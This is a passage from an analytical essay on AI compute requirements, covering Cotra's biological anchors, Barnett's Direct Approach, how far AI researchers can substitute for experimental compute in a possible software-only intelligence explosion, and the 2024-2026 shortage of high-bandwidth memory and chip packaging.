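The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word provides this feedback almost immediately, while planning a research project may take a year to provide it. If we assume for simplicity that training takes one example per parameter, 30-second examples require 10¹⁶ × 30 × (3 × 10¹⁴), or about 10³² FLOP. Eight-hour examples require about 10³⁵ FLOP, and year-long examples about 10³⁸. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

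Cotra considered three other anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds). She raised this about a thousandfold because machines learn less efficiently than children, then ruled out amounts so small that companies would already have succeeded with them. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons, assuming that 10²¹ worm-like animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each doing 10⁴ FLOP/s. The genome anchor still assumes a model that takes as much compute to run as a brain, but gives it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and assumes that each training example lasts years.

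The table gives the median for each anchor. Some of the figures come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of the report. The last column shows how long the training would take on every AI chip in operation in late 2026, assuming about 34 million H100-equivalents running at full speed and no improvement in algorithms since 2020.

| Anchor | Training FLOP | Cotra's weight | Time on all AI chips |
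|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2 days |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 47 years |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 470 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 14,000 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ to 10³⁸ | 15% | 5 to 50 million years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 47 billion years |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

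Cotra then used three trends to convert these requirements into dates. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combining the requirements with these trends gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

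Cotra's middle estimate for training is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. A computer that can do that in a year runs at about 10²⁷ FLOP/s, enough to run 100 billion copies of a model that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the central estimate. Even if better algorithms cut training compute a thousandfold without reducing the compute needed to run the model, a computer that could train it in a year could still run 100 million copies. So if Cotra's estimate is right, whoever can train the model will have an enormous workforce of copies as soon as training ends. If training takes much less compute than that, the shortage could come afterward, when everyone wants copies.

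### Barnett's framework

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), Matthew Barnett tried to estimate the requirement without relying on biology. His method, the Direct Approach, assumes that if nobody can tell an AI's mathematics papers from a mathematician's, the AI must be at least as competent as a mathematician. A hypothetical judge reads a text word by word and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge can identify a poor model within a sentence, but might need pages to identify a better one. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs, predict how fast a model's errors shrink as compute grows, so they also predict how much compute it takes to fool the judge for the length of a scientific paper.

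Barnett concluded that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be more than enough with 2022 algorithms. He treated this as a soft upper limit, since there may be easier routes to transformative AI than imitating human writing. Because the scaling laws came from ordinary internet text, he suggested correcting for harder material by adding, for example, two powers of ten. His own distribution was centered on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000, which gives roughly a two-thirds chance that the answer lies between 10²⁹ and 10³⁵.

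In May 2023, he put these probabilities on transformative AI arriving before each year:

| Before | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 18% | 34% | 43% | 50% | 54% | 78% |

The most likely year was 2029, but a long tail of later dates, partly due to possible regulation, put the median at 2045. His main test for transformative AI was whether world output rose 30% above its previous yearly peak in a single year.

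Barnett also asked what would happen if somebody released perfect human-level software immediately. At the time, the world's AI chips could do at most about 10²² FLOP/s, enough to match 10 million human brains, while the global workforce was about 3 billion people. The same calculation for late 2026 gives about 67 million brains. He concluded that even with such software, explosive growth was very unlikely within four years, because factories would first have to make many more chips. He thought superintelligent software could plausibly bring such growth much sooner, but he didn't think AI was close to that level.

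### One H100 and one brain

Barnett's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and Carlsmith estimates that each carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. The number of arithmetic operations equivalent to each signal is a matter of judgment, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

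If matching the human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2023, has enough peak speed (1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) to match about two brains. Using Moravec's lower figure, it could match about twenty, if one of the chip's operations counts as one of his instructions. However, an H100 does not do the work of two employees.

One reason is memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 can do as much arithmetic as two brains but holds 80 gigabytes, 1/1,250 of his figure for one brain. Moravec had noticed that computers of every era had about one megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second, and he thought brains did too. AI chips have about 1/25,000 of the memory that ratio predicts.

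The model that an H100 runs also has to be trained. At full speed, an H100 would take 16 years to do as much arithmetic as a brain does in 32 years, and a model trained with that much compute would still fall short of human ability, because neural networks need far more examples than people do. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of human reading.

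Even with the memory and the data, matching the brain would take the right program, which no amount of computing power can supply. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had a thirtieth of a human brain's power by Moravec's measure and used all of it for chess. FLOP/s measures how fast a machine can work, so at best it can be used to estimate when hardware will no longer be the obstacle.

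### The largest training runs

Developers often don't disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 500 times the compute Cotra estimated a human brain performs in 32 years. It is also close to the 2025 run her model assumed, which would cost a billion dollars and buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

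Newer models may have used more. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an outside analysis, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 2 × 10²⁸ for one in 2028. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but not every new model uses more than the last. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute because it got better returns from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that a much larger run would also have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company needed them for users and experiments.

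The largest training run of 2026, at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is about 77,000 times too small for Cotra's short-horizon estimate, which assumes the algorithms of 2020. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year. At those rates, six years of progress makes each FLOP between 730 and 47,000 times as effective, so the run is equivalent to between 10³⁰ and 6 × 10³¹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. The high end is more than half the short-horizon estimate, and the low end is about a hundredth of it. Even the high end is about 500 times too small for the medium-horizon estimate.

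Developers have trained models with at least 95 times as much compute as the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, so Cotra was right to give that anchor a weight of only 5%. But their models can do some very demanding intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Evidently, a model doesn't have to match the whole brain to do some of the work people thought would require a whole brain.

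### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected that evolution and AI research are such different processes that the compute used by one is no guide to the compute needed by the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the dispute, sets out his case. Cotra's own report includes an example of the mismatch. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft at a high level in 2019, took 10²³ FLOP to train. Evolution used that much in less than a second, so the evolutionary measure implies that AlphaStar should have been about as intelligent as the first jellyfish.

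Holden Karnofsky's reply is the title of his Cold Takes essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If evolution found intelligence by blind search, engineers with better methods should need less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, and AlphaStar supports that. This defense is reasonable but concedes a lot, because the claim that AI must wait for more compute needs a lower limit, and an upper limit shows only how much compute would be enough. The only low anchor Cotra offers is the human lifetime, which nobody has shown to be a minimum.

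The other main objection is that better algorithms change the requirement. Yudkowsky expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of money could have bought a working airplane in 1900. Cotra's defenders correctly answered that her model already included algorithmic progress, but this turned out to be its weakest part. She admitted, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and relied mainly on one study of image recognition. She then assumed a slower rate than the study found, in case progress on narrow tests didn't carry over to harder work.

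Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error in Cotra's dates to the assumption that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, when it actually tripled each year. Compute also grew faster than the model assumed, so the total improvement was 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the middle anchors, takes 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer measurements into an updated version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. Cotra had already brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022.

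Yudkowsky's change of paradigm has not happened so far, and the steady growth that Cotra relied on has mostly continued. But the blogger nostalgebraist was right to warn that her elaborate model depended on one or two guesses. Defenders of the compute view can still reply that better algorithms come partly from running more experiments, which also need compute. If so, compute matters even more than the anchors suggest, but we can't work out how much from estimates based on the brain.

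### Enough compute, cheap compute and the role of spending

Cotra's argument concerns whether a developer can get enough compute for a single training run. In her model, either lower prices or a larger budget can make this possible. Her spending limit of 1% of GDP would allow a run costing roughly $300 billion in today's United States, so under her model transformative AI could arrive during a severe compute shortage.

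Moravec's forecast required cheap compute, because he assumed that nobody would build a machine unless it cost less than the person it replaced. Developers have paid far more than that for the large training runs of the 2020s. His condition still applies to running the finished model, since an employer won't rent a copy that costs more than a worker.

Barnett's count of brain-equivalents adds a second requirement, that enough chips be left to run the model across the economy. At Cotra's more cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy, all the AI chips operating in late 2026 could run fewer than 7 million copies at human speed. That is far too few to take over a large share of ordinary work, unless better software greatly reduces the compute each copy needs.

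## AI research on a fixed stock of chips

If AI could improve its own software, the industry might not have to wait for more chips. Each improvement to the algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the hardware it already owned, and those researchers would find the next improvement sooner. People who study this loop call its extreme form a software-only intelligence explosion. If it is possible, transformative AI may need much less new compute than most forecasts assume. The main objection is that AI research itself uses a lot of compute.

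### Why research needs experiments

AI researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model or its training data will help. They train one small model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and try promising changes again on larger models. A method that works on a small model may fail on a big one, so researchers eventually have to run a big test, which takes much more compute.

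Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, who each propose one experiment a week, and enough chips to run all 100. AI then gives it the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. The lab's chips can still run only 100 such experiments a week, but it can now choose from 10,000 proposals, design experiments that use less computation and stop failing ones early. Progress will speed up, but how much depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

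The AI researchers need chips too. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) calculate how many AI researchers a lab can run by multiplying the efficiency of its algorithms by the compute it sets aside for them, then dividing by the compute each one needs. Doubling the efficiency therefore doubles the number of AI researchers without any new chips, and the added researchers could then raise efficiency further. But a chip running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. Some models of an intelligence explosion leave experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, covers only the chips that AI researchers run on, though it notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress.

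### A production function with a ceiling

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. They usually apply it to factories or whole economies, but it works for a research lab as well:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of software progress.
- K is the compute available for research.
- L is research labor, human and artificial.
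- α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ (rho) measures how easily labor and compute replace each other. It can't be higher than 1.

At ρ = 1, the two inputs are interchangeable, and the formula adds them up. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), in which more labor always helps but by less and less. Below 0, the inputs are complements, so adding more of one helps only up to a limit unless the other grows too. Many papers use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ, which puts the dividing line between substitutes and complements at σ = 1.

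A negative ρ puts a ceiling on progress. Raising L to a negative power is the same as dividing by a positive power of L, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows. With unlimited labor, only the compute term remains:

Y = [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × K

If K and L both start at 1 and have equal weight (α = 0.5), Y also starts at 1. The ceiling is then 0.5^(−1), or twice the starting pace, when ρ = −1, and 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the starting pace, when ρ = −0.2. The table shows the pace after various increases in labor, with compute fixed.

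| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The choice among the lower three rows makes little difference with ten times the labor, but an enormous difference with 100,000 times as much. The ceiling is proportional to K, so a lab that doubles its chips doubles its top speed.

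The ceiling also depends on the weight α. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the wider effects of automated research, gives labor a weight of 0.7 because wages make up about 70% of research spending in data from the US National Science Foundation. That leaves α = 0.3 for compute, which would raise the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from about 6 to 20. But AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If those estimates are right, α is probably above a half and the ceiling is lower than in the table.

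### The dispute over how low the ceiling is

Epoch AI has argued for a low value of ρ. In a post quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), it said it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy, where inputs are often complementary. One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, Epoch AI expected a software-only explosion to fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

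Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates that this value would cap progress at about six times today's pace. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace. Forethought doubts that any of these estimates tells us much about AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The estimates also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

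Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to 0, possibly because firms eventually reorganize production around whatever has become plentiful. A factory may need decades to do this, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks.

Forethought's best argument is that K should measure the experiments a lab can run rather than the chips it has. When a lab's algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. A skeptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that these need more compute as models grow. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute,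 which meant the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. This is a good reply to the claim that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, but it is weaker evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because the compute available for smaller experiments was growing quickly throughout those years.

Forethought also thinks a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible, because a lab with unlimited expert attention could, for example, run smaller tests or optimize every piece of software. Forethought bases this judgment on conversations with AI researchers and acknowledges that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling.

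Its own best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It says the exact value within that range makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but this seems to understate the difference. With 1,000 times the labor, progress is 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ is 0. Forethought, a critic of the low ceiling, still gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) in under a year.

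### Estimates from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If a company buys far more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are probably substitutes. If it hardly changes that ratio, they are probably complements.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion is possible when σ is above 1, as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if each advance makes the next one so much easier that a human staff of constant size would have set one off anyway, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

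They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured research compute directly, σ was 2.58, which implies that labor can easily replace compute. When they counted how many near-frontier experiments the compute could run, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

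A made-up case shows how the same facts can support both results. Suppose compute falls to a tenth of its old price relative to wages, and a lab responds by using 100 times as much per researcher. Compute then looks like a substitute for labor, with σ = 2 (the logarithm of 100 divided by that of 10). But suppose the largest training runs also become 100 times bigger over the same years. A near-frontier experiment then costs ten times as much as before relative to wages, and the lab still runs the same number per researcher. It hasn't replaced any of these experiments with labor, so σ = 0.

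The right answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which company accounts can't show. The data are also poor. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Nobody outside the labs knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. That is a serious problem for the second estimate, which is meant to measure how labs respond to the cost of those experiments.

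The first estimate isn't secure either. It stays well above 1 when the paper drops 2024 or uses only DeepMind's figures, but it falls to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. The paper calls this result qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that a fixed stock of compute eventually limits the pace of research. At 0.89, that limit would still be more than 300 times the starting pace (if α = 0.5), so research would approach it only late in the process.

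### TasteVal and the compute that good judgment saves

A more direct approach is to test how much compute a better researcher saves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) introduces a benchmark of "experimental taste", the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Its eight AI research tasks are secret, but a published example is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

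The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code and reports the results. This agent is the same in every run, so a model can't do well just by programming better. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100 and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If a model needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20, its compute multiplier is 2.

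Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. On tasks like these, a lab that replaced its experts with Opus 5.5 would reach the same results in less than half the time on the same hardware. This is evidence against a tight ceiling because it shows that better thinking can substitute for computation.

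But the models haven't become better at going beyond the experts nearly as fast. Judged by the quality of the final result, whatever compute it took, they have doubled their performance only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. An explosion needs new improvements, and reaching a known level sooner helps only if the time saved leads to some. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was missing from the existing literature. (The human experts didn't produce any either.)

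The experiments are also tiny. An H100 running at full speed for 40 hours performs about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used in the largest known training run. TasteVal therefore provides little evidence about whether good judgment can replace near-frontier experiments, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. Every task also has a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

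The 40 hours don't include the compute the AI researcher uses to think. A run with Opus 5.5 costs $282 on average. At $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on the H100 cost $100, so most of the money goes on running the AI agents. An expert's run is far more expensive, at $9,123, most of it salary. But a lab with a fixed stock of chips would have to use them for both the AI's thinking and the experiments. Making Opus 5.0 think more between experiments raised its efficiency 1.38-fold and its total cost by 53%, but the interval for the efficiency ratio (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no gain.

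### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI self-improvement may slow down because ideas get harder to find, even if compute doesn't limit it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff. In their basic model, each improvement in algorithms speeds up research by making AI more capable, but slows it down by leaving fewer easy discoveries. Progress keeps accelerating if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, counting both effects.

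They measure AI ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index and calculate that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though they see signs that the figure is rising. They also warn that it could fall again if compute for experiments became the bottleneck.

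Their 9% leaves out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn add it, and estimate that each index point makes experimental compute go about 15% further. If AI directed every experiment in a lab and no research money went to people, that would make progress self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If people still take a third of the research budget, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and once experiments take more than about 30% of spending, it is not self-sustaining at all. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a forecasting model from some of the people behind AI 2027, the chance that improving taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call both results naive extrapolations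 because they assume that findings from a single H100 carry over to a frontier lab.

### Faster research at Anthropic and OpenAI

The best evidence from inside a frontier lab comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on models, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

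*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. More chips may still have contributed, because labs also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli points out that METR did not rule out growth in that use. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." A company whose researchers can now test many more ideas has good reason to give them more chips.

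Tadepalli's calculation uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the ρ = 0 case of the production function, so it puts no ceiling on progress. If AI doubles effective research labor and the company doubles its research compute, progress doubles. With compute fixed, progress would be only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute.

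The two accounts are compatible, because AI may well be the reason Anthropic wanted more research compute. But Tadepalli's division is the relevant one for a lab that can't get more chips. The division assumes that extra compute is available at a steady price. If the cost rises steeply as a company adds compute, the company will add less, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. By Tadepalli's figures, that share returns to 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

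METR also expected no significant shortage of experimental compute over the next 12 months. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so this forecast is about a company that keeps getting more chips. Nobody has yet observed a frontier lab automating its research while its compute stayed flat.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models. These are success rates on individual tasks, and a lab could automate every such task and still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

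*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and that the heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000. At TasteVal's rate of $2.50 per H100 per hour, $2,400 would rent 40 H100s for a full day. List prices include a profit margin, so the real number of chips is probably smaller, but still large enough to make automated research labor a significant use of compute. With a fixed stock, OpenAI would have to take those chips away from experiments, training or customers.

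## The shortage of packaging and high-bandwidth memory, 2024 to 2026

Frontier labs have never had to work with a fixed stock of chips, because manufacturers have kept making more. From 2024 to 2026, the supply of high-bandwidth memory and packaging limited how many AI chips manufacturers could finish more than the supply of logic dies did. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and packaging joins them to the memory.

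### How a memory stack is built and joined to a processor

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, comes as flat chips that sit some distance from the processor. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a manufacturer thins DRAM dies, etches thousands of tiny holes through them and fills the holes with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. It then stacks eight or twelve of the dies on a base die that controls the flow of data in and out.

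TSMC then sets the stacks and the logic die side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, and attaches the interposer to a substrate that connects to the circuit board. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between logic and memory. Failures at this stage are expensive because the manufacturer has to throw away the logic die and the memory along with the faulty package.

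### Why AI chips need fast memory

Capacity is how much data a memory can hold, and bandwidth is how quickly the processor can read that data. A language model needs both, because to produce each token the processor has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the text so far. The cache grows with the length of the text, so an AI agent that works through long documents for hours needs far more memory than a chatbot answering one question.

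Designers can't get enough bandwidth by attaching more ordinary memory, because the wires leave a chip at its edges and there is only so much edge. Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares what fits along the same 11 to 13 millimeters:

- An HBM4 stack, the newest kind, has 2,048 data lines that each carry about 10 billion bits a second. Dividing by 8 bits per byte gives about 2.5 terabytes a second.
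- DDR5, the current ordinary memory, has 64 lines at up to 8 billion bits a second, which gives 64 gigabytes a second. A generous allowance of 128 lines gives 128.

HBM4 is therefore 20 to 40 times as fast for the same stretch of edge. If that stretch connects to memory holding 36 gigabytes of a model's parameters, and the chip has to read all of them for every token, it can do so about 70 times a second with HBM4 and fewer than 4 times with DDR5. Each reading can serve many users, so the chip's total output is higher than these rates in both cases, but with DDR5 each user would wait at least a quarter of a second for each token.

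Some AI work could tolerate the delay. Patel thinks Anthropic could already sell a version of its best model at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, but doesn't because nobody wants a slow model. He was judging demand in early 2026, before most of that year's rise in memory prices, and some customers may change their minds as fast memory gets more expensive.

The speed also requires a lot of silicon. An HBM die is larger than an ordinary die that holds the same data because the vertical wires and wide interface take up area. Stacking wastes more silicon. If each layer bonds correctly 98% of the time (a made-up rate), only 78% of twelve-layer stacks will have every layer bonded correctly.

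According to Patel, a wafer of ordinary memory yields three to four times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), a note from a Taiwanese market research firm, implies a slightly smaller gap. It estimates that HBM will take 22% of the three big makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but supply only 9% of the bits. The other 78% of the wafers would supply 91%, so a wafer of ordinary memory would yield about 2.9 times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. By either estimate, each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three or four gigabytes that could have gone into phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

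### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates how much of the supply of each component went into their chips:

| Quarter | Share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity | Share of world HBM supply |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January to March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| July to September 2025 | 86% | 92% |
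| October to December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Around the start of 2025, the four companies were using nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then raised that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 within a year, and the companies' share of it fell even though they were having more chips packaged than before.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also became scarcer over the same months, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on an H100. Chinese companies had also been stockpiling HBM until American export controls cut them off in December 2024. By the end of 2025, the four designers had used up the supply that China could no longer buy.

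By May 2026 all three HBM makers were effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. This is better evidence of a shortage than AI companies' large share of purchases, since they could buy nearly all of a product that nobody else wants. Epoch AI also warns that its HBM figure for the last quarter of 2025 depends heavily on guesses about inventory.

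Logic was easier to get. The four designers used about 10% of the most advanced logic wafers in 2025, and Apple probably used more of the newest ones, at 3 nanometers, than all four together. A chip designer who needs more logic can outbid a phone company for wafers that TSMC already makes. In packaging and HBM, there were hardly any other buyers to outbid, so further growth had to wait for new production lines.

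Epoch AI's quarterly estimates above put the designers' share of packaging at an average of about 87% for 2025, while a separate Epoch AI analysis puts it at over 90%. Most of the gap arises because the separate analysis compares the chips sold in 2025 with the capacity available about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC would have packaged them. It therefore covers capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025. Because TSMC was adding capacity throughout, that period contains about 600,000 wafers of capacity, compared with about 640,000 for calendar 2025. If the four designers needed 555,000 wafers, they used 92.5% of the smaller total and 87% of the larger one. The two analyses also count unsold inventory differently.

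The same data show what the designers spent on components, in billions of dollars:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| Packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Logic | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

HBM accounts for almost two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of spending rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. The widest error ranges for HBM's share (42% to 62%, then 54% to 73%) overlap a little, but it is much more likely that the share rose. Epoch AI attributes the rise to the larger amount of memory on each chip, and the big price increases came later.

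### Why the memory makers couldn't expand

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron lost money on memory in 2023, and they stopped building fabs because prices had been low for years. Patel says the market didn't really recover until 2025, and that the companies took three to six months to start building after prices rose. A fab takes about two years to build, so he expected no meaningful new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the companies could order more machines but wouldn't have the space to install them.

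Patel says his firm was warning of the shortage in 2024, because models that reason at length need a large KV cache. The memory makers had just been through a year of losses and understandably wanted more than an analyst's forecast before spending billions. Market conditions also gave them reason to doubt it. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that when Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 purchases in May 2025, buyers still had more bargaining power and secured HBM prices well below those of 2025. TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM* had predicted a price war. Then, in the third quarter, cloud companies installed more AI servers than expected and began stocking up on ordinary server memory too.

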